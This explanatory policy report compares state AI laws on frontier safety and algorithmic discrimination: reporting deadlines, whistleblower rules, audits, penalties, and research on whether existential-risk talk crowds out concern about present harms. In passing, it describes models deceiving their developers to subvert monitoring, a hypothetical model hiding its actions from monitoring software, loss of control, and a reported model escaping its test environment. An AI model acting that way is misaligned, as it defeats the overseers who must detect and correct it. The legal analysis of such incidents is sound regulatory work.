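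All three states let developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify their redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What they must report, and how fast

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, which can be any of four things:

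- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

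Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If someone stole the weights of a leading model, these laws would not require the developer to report it to the state unless the theft led to an injury. Some incidents involving frontier models in 2026 fell outside SB 53's definition.

The states differ most on how quickly a developer must report an incident. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it. Illinois allows 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, and its law lists both a reasonable belief and a firm determination as starting points. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police instead of the agency that receives ordinary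 reports.

Suppose that on a Monday morning, engineers at a large developer find strong signs in an internal model's logs that it has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and they confirm it on Friday. The Illinois report would be due by Thursday morning, before the company is certain. If the company dates its discovery from Friday, the California report would not be due for another two weeks. A developer operating in all three states will probably work to the shortest deadline, and it will have to send three near-identical reports.

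Incident reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York is creating an office to receive them within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In Illinois, they go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The public can also submit reports, but the agencies only have to review those from developers.

Large developers must also give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but New York and Illinois must approve the change. These summaries matter because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the public transparency report is due only at release. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from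 public records laws.

State agencies can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

California and Illinois protect some whistleblowers at frontier developers, which can help the states learn what companies leave out of their own reports. Developers may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, or use contracts to silence them, when they disclose certain information. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the frontier law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and share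 the disclosures with officers and directors quarterly.

California's protection is stronger in court. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also award her attorney's fees. Illinois instead added the new act to its general whistleblower statute. The Illinois clause that exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests seems to contain a drafting error, because it refers to Section 30, which covers a different subject, instead of Section 20. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labor law.

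Each state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. A company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit, or about customers and insurers treating a violation as evidence of carelessness.

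These penalties go to the state and do not compensate victims. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary state law, because all three acts leave existing rights and remedies in place.

### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
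| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, with special court remedies | None in the act | Yes, with the general whistleblower statute |
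| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First state report on incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
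| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

Published summaries differ on some of these dates. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) lists an effective date of March 19, 2026 for a section of the original RAISE Act. The legislature repealed that text and replaced it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, which reproduces the new version as it stood on November 10, 2026, gives January 1, 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7 as the date the governor signed the Illinois bill. The Daily Herald reported that he signed it on a Monday, which was July 6.

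The disclosure statement is the closest thing to a license in any of these laws. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The developer must name its owners and contact people and pay its share of the cost of running the program. The statement does not have to address whether the model is safe, but the fees give each agency funding that does not depend on the yearly state budget. Colorado's attorney general has no such funding for the discrimination law.

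California and Illinois have also barred cities from passing their own frontier AI rules. California's ban covers any such rule adopted since the start of 2025. New York City regulated automated hiring decisions without waiting for a state law, but cities in California and Illinois cannot act ahead of their states on catastrophic risk.

### SB 1047 and the duties that did not survive

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Like SB 53, SB 1047 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it combined with a training cost of more than $100 million, and it required a written safety protocol. SB 1047 went further by requiring a developer to have the ability, before training began, to shut down the model and every copy under its control. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care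 to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could have sought penalties tied to the cost of training if a violation led to death or other serious harm.

Opponents argued that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose tool, and that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Wiener narrowed the bill in response so that, for instance, the shutdown duty would not have applied to copies outside the developer's control.

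Governor Newsom raised a different objection in his veto message, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, criteria closer to those the discrimination laws use to set their scope.

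SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticized in his veto message but dropped the liability and shutdown duties that developers had fought. The legislature's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The veto message alone therefore does not explain why Newsom signed this bill and not the earlier one. A more likely explanation is that a law about publishing safety plans burdened developers much less, and most of the large ones were already publishing such plans voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the academics whom Newsom had consulted also recommended transparency and incident reporting. Lawmakers cited the academics' principles in the findings.

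SB 53 keeps traces of SB 1047's duties. The legislature found that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no section of SB 53 requires due care. A developer's framework must describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to include a shutdown procedure. SB 53 also revives SB 1047's proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, though planning can start only if the legislature provides money.

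New York had a similar but shorter dispute. The version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to replace the text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

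The two sides followed a common Albany practice in which the governor signs a bill after lawmakers agree to amend it in the next session. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They removed the ban on unsafe releases, cut the penalties by 90% and replaced a test based on training cost with California's revenue test. The legislature kept the 72-hour deadline and gained the new office. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents both as protections that California lacks.

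### Why only Illinois requires audits

SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit by an outside party, and an earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits. The California Assembly gave SB 53 its final form on September 5, 2025, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), and that version requires no audit. Instead, a large developer must disclose how it uses third parties to assess its models and how far they were involved in each assessment, but it can comply by reporting that no outside party took part.

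California's law most likely omits audits because Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed a bill that required them a year earlier. There were also practical objections: few people outside the developers have the skills to audit a frontier lab, no settled standard exists, and every outsider with access to unreleased models is a security risk. New York's lawmakers had dropped audits from the RAISE Act before Hochul's negotiations, and her insistence on matching California left little chance of restoring them. A 2026 bill by Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, would require yearly outside audits in New York. It was in committee when Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* described it.

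Illinois acted after two large states had already settled the basic text, so its lawmakers could focus on adding to it. The Senate adopted four floor amendments before passing the bill on May 21, 2026, and the legislature completed passage on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor Pritzker supported a state-led standard and had not previously vetoed a similar bill. Lawmakers also addressed some practical objections in the bill. They delayed audits until 2028 to give auditors time to develop methods, and they allowed developers to require that auditors work on company premises and to forbid them to copy documents.

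Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the sections on frameworks and transparency. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must describe material deviations from the act, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also receives a redacted copy, so the state may never see what the developer removed.

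Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the change as a move from transparency to verification, but the auditor verifies only that a company did what it said it would do. If a developer's framework sets a weak threshold for dangerous capabilities and the developer applies it faithfully, the developer should pass the audit. Auditors may recommend improvements only to the company's compliance processes.

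New York City's hiring audits give another reason for caution, since there too the audited company hires the auditor. Illinois has two advantages, though. A developer must publish its audit whatever the result, and the state will have a public list of the companies that must be audited. It would be obvious if one of a handful of known developers had not published an audit, whereas researchers in New York City could not tell whether an employer without an audit needed one.

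### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, but the public can see only part of how developers have responded. Anyone can compare a company's framework with the transparency reports for its models. If a company promised in its framework to use outside testers for models above a certain capability, and its report on such a model listed no outside tester, a watchdog group would have grounds to allege a breach. Proving it would be harder, because the framework might allow exceptions and the company may have redacted the relevant passage.

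Published frameworks are also weak evidence that the law has changed anything. The legislature found in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing them, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. A better test would be whether frameworks have become more specific since January, and whether companies have followed them when a release was urgent.

Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must issue yearly reports on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's thresholds by the same date. Until then, the number of incidents that developers have reported is not public, so a lack of public reports does not mean there were no incidents. The attorney general would have to go to court to collect a penalty, so a contested case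 would be public, but an inquiry that ended in a private warning might not be.

Even the yearly reports may disclose little, because officials must combine and anonymize the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The law covers so few companies that almost any detail about an incident could identify the developer involved.

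## What separates two statutes from one framework

Illinois regulates algorithmic discrimination and catastrophic risk in two separate acts. Connecticut covers both in one act, SB 5, which became law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). S&P Global (2026) wrote that SB 5 combines these and other AI topics "into a single framework". But putting two subjects in one bill changes less than the other ways lawmakers can join them, and SB 5 requires companies to do hardly more about the two harms together than Illinois's separate acts do.

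### Four tests

Four questions show how closely lawmakers have joined the two harms:

- Do the rules on both sit in one act or other instrument?
- Does one definition of risk or harm cover both a biased decision and a catastrophe?
- Must the same company take the same step, such as an assessment or a report, for both?
- Does one office enforce the rules on both?

A law can meet any number of these tests, so "single" and "separate" are two ends of a scale. The test about duties matters most because it concerns what companies have to do. If the legislature could repeal everything it enacted about one harm without changing any duty about the other, it passed two laws under one number.

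A shared definition of AI does not show that two statutes form one framework. Rice and colleagues found in 2024 that state lawmakers had largely settled on the definition written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so even unrelated bills share it. The industry's call for one rulebook is also irrelevant to this question. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the phrase means one national law in place of many state laws, and Congress could pass a national law on frontier models alone.

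### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one regulation with separate chapters for different kinds of AI. The chapter on high-risk systems covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. A company that supplies a system for these uses must manage its risks, check its data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. Another chapter covers general-purpose models, which are roughly what US state laws call foundation models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against attack.

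These heavier duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models. CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds, so the EU's top tier covered about six times as many known models as the states' threshold did.

The Act's chapters share basic definitions. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, with no minimum death toll or dollar loss. A serious incident can be a death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Under that definition, the vendor of a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women and the developer of a model that helps cause a blackout could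 both have to report. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois could cover only the blackout, and only if it met their much higher threshold for harm. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how model developers can comply, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure and fifteen to report harm to fundamental rights.

The EU still handles discrimination and frontier safety mostly separately. Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk chapter, while the European Commission enforces the chapter on models through its AI Office. The AI Act thus passes the first two tests, passes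 the third mainly on incident reports, and largely fails the fourth.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is more unified because an organization applies the same four functions to any risk. It assigns responsibility and sets policy (govern), identifies the system's context and possible harms (map), tests and tracks those harms (measure), and decides which to deal with first (manage). In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks, including harmful bias and easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons. A bank reviewing a loan model and a laboratory reviewing a frontier model could follow the same steps.

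NIST could write one process for such different harms partly because it left the hardest decisions to the user. The framework doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, and no one enforces it. A company could work through all four functions, decide that weapons misuse was a greater concern than bias, and spend nearly all its money on preventing misuse. To make the framework binding, a state would need to add thresholds, deadlines and penalties, and its lawmakers would have to decide how much of each harm was too much.

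### Connecticut's SB 5

The enacted text, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections on a wide range of topics.

| Sections | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written terms for paid AI subscriptions |
| 2 | Whistleblowers at frontier developers |
| 3 | Plan for a program to test AI products under relaxed rules |
| 4–6 | AI companions, with extra limits for minors |
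| 7–14 | Automated tools in employment decisions |
| 15 | Embedded data showing that AI made an image, recording or video |
| 26 | Whether mass layoffs are related to AI |
| 33 | Pilot program for independent checks of AI models |
| 35 | Technology fellow for the attorney general |
| 37–38 | State agencies' own use of AI |
| 39 | Social media feeds and minors |
| All others | Training, education, research, advice to lawmakers and economic development |

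Only section 2 of SB 5 deals directly with catastrophic risk. Like California's law, it protects safety staff who report such a risk from retaliation and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The deadline for SB 5's channel is January 1, 2027. SB 5 requires no safety plan or incident report. The maximum penalty under section 2 is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million under California's frontier law. Section 2's definition of catastrophic risk omits models that evade human control, one of the three routes to such a risk in the other states' laws.

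The employment sections work differently. From October 1, 2027, an employer must give applicants and workers written notice before it uses an automated tool as a substantial factor in a decision about them. The notice must include the tool's purpose and trade name, and the kinds and sources of personal data it processes. Using such a tool is not a defense to a discrimination complaint, and the state's human rights commission or a court may consider how thoroughly the employer tested for bias.

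Three provisions come close to covering both harms. The first, another part of section 2, bars a frontier developer from adopting any policy or contract that lets it punish an employee for using the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected illegal conduct, so it should protect an engineer who reports unlawful bias as well as one who reports a danger to the public. This is the only binding duty on private companies in SB 5 that covers both harms, and it mostly reinforces a protection employees already had.

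Under the verification pilot in section 33, up to five outside organizations will check AI models against standards for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy harms and "other harms". Each organization proposes which risks it will check, so a single organization could cover both bias and weapons misuse. Companies don't have to take part. A company can use its verification as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage, so it is of little use in a typical discrimination case.

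Section 38 requires state agencies to follow state standards when they use AI for functions that materially affect people's "rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare", and to complete an impact assessment for AI they buy. One assessment can therefore cover both bias and physical danger, but frontier developers do not have to complete it for the models they build.

By these tests, SB 5 is an omnibus act. Its two main sets of rules are in the same bill and are mostly enforced by the attorney general. They share no definition of risk, and the legislature could repeal section 2 without changing what an employer must tell an applicant. S&P Global also quoted a lawyer on a safe harbor in SB 5 that could give companies a presumption of compliance. The Senate had removed that program, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and the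 pilot it added gives no presumption in cases the state brings.

### The Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, enacted in June 2025, is closer to a single framework in form, with one set of definitions, one enforcer and one scale of penalties for a list of banned uses of AI. No one may build or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights. Other bans cover systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and they face limits on identifying people from biometric data.

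The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers uncurable. A state licensing agency can also impose sanctions after a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends them.

Most of the Texas act's bans on private companies depend on intent, and under the act disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. A Texas employer whose resume scorer passes men at twice the rate of women has not violated the act unless someone meant that to happen, although it may have violated older civil rights law. A frontier developer whose model helps a stranger make a nerve agent has not violated it either, because the developer did not aim to encourage an attack. The act also shields a defendant when another person uses its system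 in a prohibited way. It therefore covers several harms under a common structure but leaves out unintended bias and unintended catastrophes, the main concerns of the other states' laws.

The first draft of the Texas law, from December 2024, was broader. It would have required impact assessments of high-risk systems and imposed duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the summary in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. The final text still presumes that a company used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", though no section of that chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase is probably left over from the draft. A company that finds its own violation through internal review also has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile. The profile covers both bias and weapons, so following it can help a company defend itself against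 a claim about either, but Texas doesn't require companies to follow it.

### Why states tend to pass two laws

The two families of law regulate different companies. Any employer or lender can make a biased decision, but only a handful of developers can train a frontier model. A single trigger would not work for both. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would exempt almost every employer, and a trigger based on consequential decisions would miss a model that helps someone build a weapon, because no one made a decision about the victims.

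The evidence differs too. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that evaluators of a single-task tool know its purpose and inputs, and can compare its predictions with known outcomes in a test that others can repeat. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators rely on benchmark questions that are often unlike the ways people use it. A regulator can calculate a hiring tool's selection rates from last year's applicants, but must rely on forecasts and laboratory tests to assess the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

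How a legislature divides its work also matters. California's two 2024 bills had different authors and began in different chambers. In Connecticut, the General Law Committee introduced SB 5, and in Texas, a select committee on AI heard testimony before lawmakers wrote the 2025 act. Both broad acts came from legislatures where a committee had taken up AI as a separate subject, though two states are too few to prove much. States that wanted a frontier law also had an existing text to work from that covered only that subject. CSIS found that key state lawmakers coordinated their bills, and that many of the same companies and academics worked on the state bills and the EU's Code of Practice.

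State constitutions can also give lawmakers a legal reason to pass separate statutes. Many limit each bill to one subject, chiefly to stop lawmakers from winning votes for an unpopular measure by attaching it to a popular one. These rules vary widely among the six states.

| State | Limit on ordinary bills | How courts apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | One subject | Strictly at times; the state supreme court has struck down whole acts |
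| Colorado | One subject, clearly expressed in the title | Parts must have a proper connection; courts enforce the limit most visibly on ballot initiatives |
| California | One subject, expressed in the title | Loosely; parts must be reasonably germane to a common theme |
| Texas | One subject | Very loosely; courts rarely strike down a law on this ground |
| New York | None for general laws; the rule covers only private and local bills | Not relevant to statewide AI laws |
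| Connecticut | None | Not applicable |

In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court voided an entire act for violating the state's single-subject rule. The act began as a short bill about making prisoners pay for their own incarceration and grew to include a fee on fuel and a sex-offender notification law. The state defended it as a bill about public safety, but the court found that subject too broad to connect the parts. A bill on both hiring bias and biological weapons would have a better defense, since every part would regulate AI, but if the defense failed, Illinois would lose both sets of rules.

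California's Supreme Court has also limited how broad a bill's subject can be, holding in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987) that "fiscal affairs" was too broad for a bill that changed many unrelated laws. "Regulation of artificial intelligence" is much narrower and would probably be allowed. Colorado's title requirement may have had more practical effect. The title of its 2024 act referred to consumer protections in interactions with AI systems, and a duty to prevent nerve-agent attacks would have fit badly under that title.

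These rules help explain some of the caution in Illinois and Colorado, but New York's legislature could have covered hiring tools in the RAISE Act without facing that problem and chose not to.

### The case for one framework

Supporters of merging the two statutes can point out that a company can use the same general-purpose model to screen job applicants and write software, and a stranger can try to use it to plan an attack. With shared definitions, the developer would describe the model once, and lawmakers would be less likely to write conflicting terms. Alberto Hernandez, a technology attorney, told S&P Global that Connecticut's approach would age better because AI regulation would grow into a broader question "about power, safety and accountability".

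Wang and colleagues show the problems that can arise when lawmakers use one definition for both kinds of AI. New York's Assembly Bill 6453-B, a version of the RAISE Act, defined AI in terms of predictions, recommendations and decisions, though its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly about generative systems. Conversely, New Mexico's HB 60 covered systems that generate content but required disclosures about datasets and factors that make sense mainly for single-task tools. The EU avoided much of this by combining a few general definitions with separate ones for each chapter. Shared definitions therefore help only to the extent that lawmakers also define some terms separately.

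A single enforcer could build one technical staff instead of two. Engineers who can examine a frontier model could also help investigate a biased scoring tool, and sharing them would matter most in an office as thinly staffed as Colorado's. But states can share staff without merging statutes, and Connecticut already gives its attorney general most of the work under both parts of SB 5. In a joint office, one budget cut or one hostile director would also weaken enforcement on both subjects.

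The strongest argument for merging the two statutes is that officials would have to compare the harms in public. When a legislature passes two laws in different years, no one has to say how much effort each harm deserves. Suppose an agency with $1 million could either audit hiring tools and prevent 200 unlawful rejections a year, or test frontier models and cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The testing would save a tenth of a life a year on average.

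They would also have to make that choice with very unreliable estimates. The estimate for the attack could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and people disagree about how to weigh lost jobs against lost lives even when the estimates are good. NIST's process leaves each company to make the choice privately, and the EU's legislators gave each subject its own chapter without ranking them. A merged law makes an open comparison possible, but lawmakers would have to require one, and neither the EU nor NIST has done so.

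### The case for separate statutes

The best argument for separate statutes is that duties work when they fit the company and the harm. Wang and colleagues argue that hiring, credit and tenant-screening tools raise similar concerns about fairness and accountability, which gives lawmakers a coherent basis for common rules such as Colorado's. General-purpose models have no shared purpose, so rules that apply to the model itself rely on features like computing power and become broad in scope but "shallow in substance".

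That argument also counts against the frontier laws, which use computing power to decide whom they cover. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and impacts instead. This is sound advice for discrimination, because the state can regulate an employer or lender before it makes a decision. It works less well for weapons, because an attacker will not file an impact assessment and the developer is often the only company that can put a safeguard in place beforehand. The frontier laws also attempt less than a general law on models would, since they use the threshold to address only one narrow set of harms.

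A single framework can also tailor duties to different risks, as the EU's does by chapter. But separate statutes let lawmakers amend, repeal or defend one law without reopening the other. Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told S&P Global that legislators may prefer stand-alone laws because they are easier to update. She also said that a separate Colorado bill on AI whistleblowers had drawn criticism for covering only a narrow group of developers.

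Separate statutes have only a modest advantage, because lawmakers can also amend one chapter of a larger law, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models. Separation protects a law most when opponents want to repeal or block the other one. Colorado repealed its entire 2024 act to satisfy critics of its discrimination duties. If the act had included a chapter on frontier models, its supporters would have had to negotiate to keep that chapter in the replacement, even if no one had objected to it.

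## Whether one kind of risk pushes the other off the agenda

Defenders of separate statutes also worry that, even if nobody tries to repeal a combined law, one of its two subjects might get most of the hearings, headlines and investigators, leaving very little for the other. People who make this argument, known as crowding out, usually expect discrimination to be neglected in favor of catastrophic risk. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, for example, argued in 2023 that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes.

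Crowding out could affect four things. The first is public concern, or how much people worry about a harm and want the government to act. The second is legislative time, which covers the hearings, drafting and floor votes that fit into a session. The third is political capital, the goodwill that sponsors and governors use up when they push a bill past its opponents. The fourth is enforcement staff, the investigators, lawyers and engineers who make companies comply.

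As a case for separate statutes, the argument has four premises:

1. Each of these resources is fixed, so whatever one harm gains, the other loses.
2. The two harms draw on the same supply.
3. Putting both in one instrument sharpens the competition, because the same sponsors, officials and budget must serve both.
4. Separate laws relieve the competition.

The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. Two bills need two sets of hearings, so if a legislature has a fixed number of hearing days, separation could worsen the competition for time. Separation is more likely to help after the laws pass, if each has its own funding.

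### Public concern

Psychologists call the first premise, applied to worry, the "finite pool of worry". According to *The Human Effect Requires Affect* (2020), a paper on communicating about climate change, concern about other risks falls when worry about one rises. The paper also describes single-action bias, in which a person takes one step against a risk, feels relieved and does nothing more. A legislature might lose interest in the same way after passing one AI law.

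Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern directly. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

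Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If concern about existential risk crowds out concern about present harms, people who read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of present harms | February | May | June |
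|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 scale | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 scale | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 scale | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 scale | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven effects were positive, the opposite of what crowding out would produce, but only the first remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. People in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

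The only sign of crowding out came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower (out of ten). After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The effect did not recur in June, when a larger experiment asked the same question. The May result was probably chance, though both experiments could have missed a small real effect.

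These experiments are better evidence about readers than about legislatures. Participants read five short items once, and years of coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate every harm as serious, whereas a budget committee has to choose which to address. The existential risks in the headlines were also far larger than the catastrophes the state frontier laws cover. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

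A blog post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, treats the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than the result can support. If the two worries reinforced each other, the increase in February should have held up in June, but it shrank and was no longer significant after correction. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, gives a fairer reading. It says the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

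Studies of campaign messages suggest that discrimination also competes with other issues for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk did worst. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages moment by moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all of them. It began with current problems, moved to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and ended with future dangers.

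This supports the view that people can take in both kinds of risk together. But the current problems in that story were jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy, not bias in hiring or lending. Focus groups are small, and the Engagious ones tested messages written to win support for safety rules, so they are weak evidence of what the public cares about most. They suggest that a campaign about AI can leave out discrimination even when catastrophe hasn't replaced it.

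### Bills and laws by subject

Time within a legislative session is limited, but lawmakers have introduced many more AI bills each year. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 bills in 2023. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 did. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), which used a different tracker, counts more than 800 introduced for the 2026 sessions by March 20 of that year.

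Most state AI bills deal with subjects other than discrimination or catastrophic risk, such as deepfakes, school policies and study commissions. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) left out most such bills and found 210 in 2025 that could affect how private companies build or use AI. In its classification, bills on automated or high-risk decisions made up 11.7 percent, employment bills 9.6 percent, and bills on frontier and foundation models 2.9 percent. Bills on AI safety more generally, including testing and whistleblowers, made up 5.4 percent, and some of these were also frontier bills.

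| Year | Automated decisions and discrimination | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bills in California and elsewhere; no broad state law | No bill |
| 2024 | At least seven bills on "high-risk" AI systems and at least ten on automated decision tools; Colorado and Illinois enacted laws | California's SB 1047 passed and the governor vetoed it |
| 2025 | 11.7 percent of tracked bills, plus 9.6 percent on employment; no new stand-alone law on high-risk decisions | 2.9 percent of tracked bills; California and New York enacted laws |
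| 2026 | Colorado cut back its act; Connecticut and California enacted narrower rules on employment | Illinois enacted a law; Connecticut protected whistleblowers |

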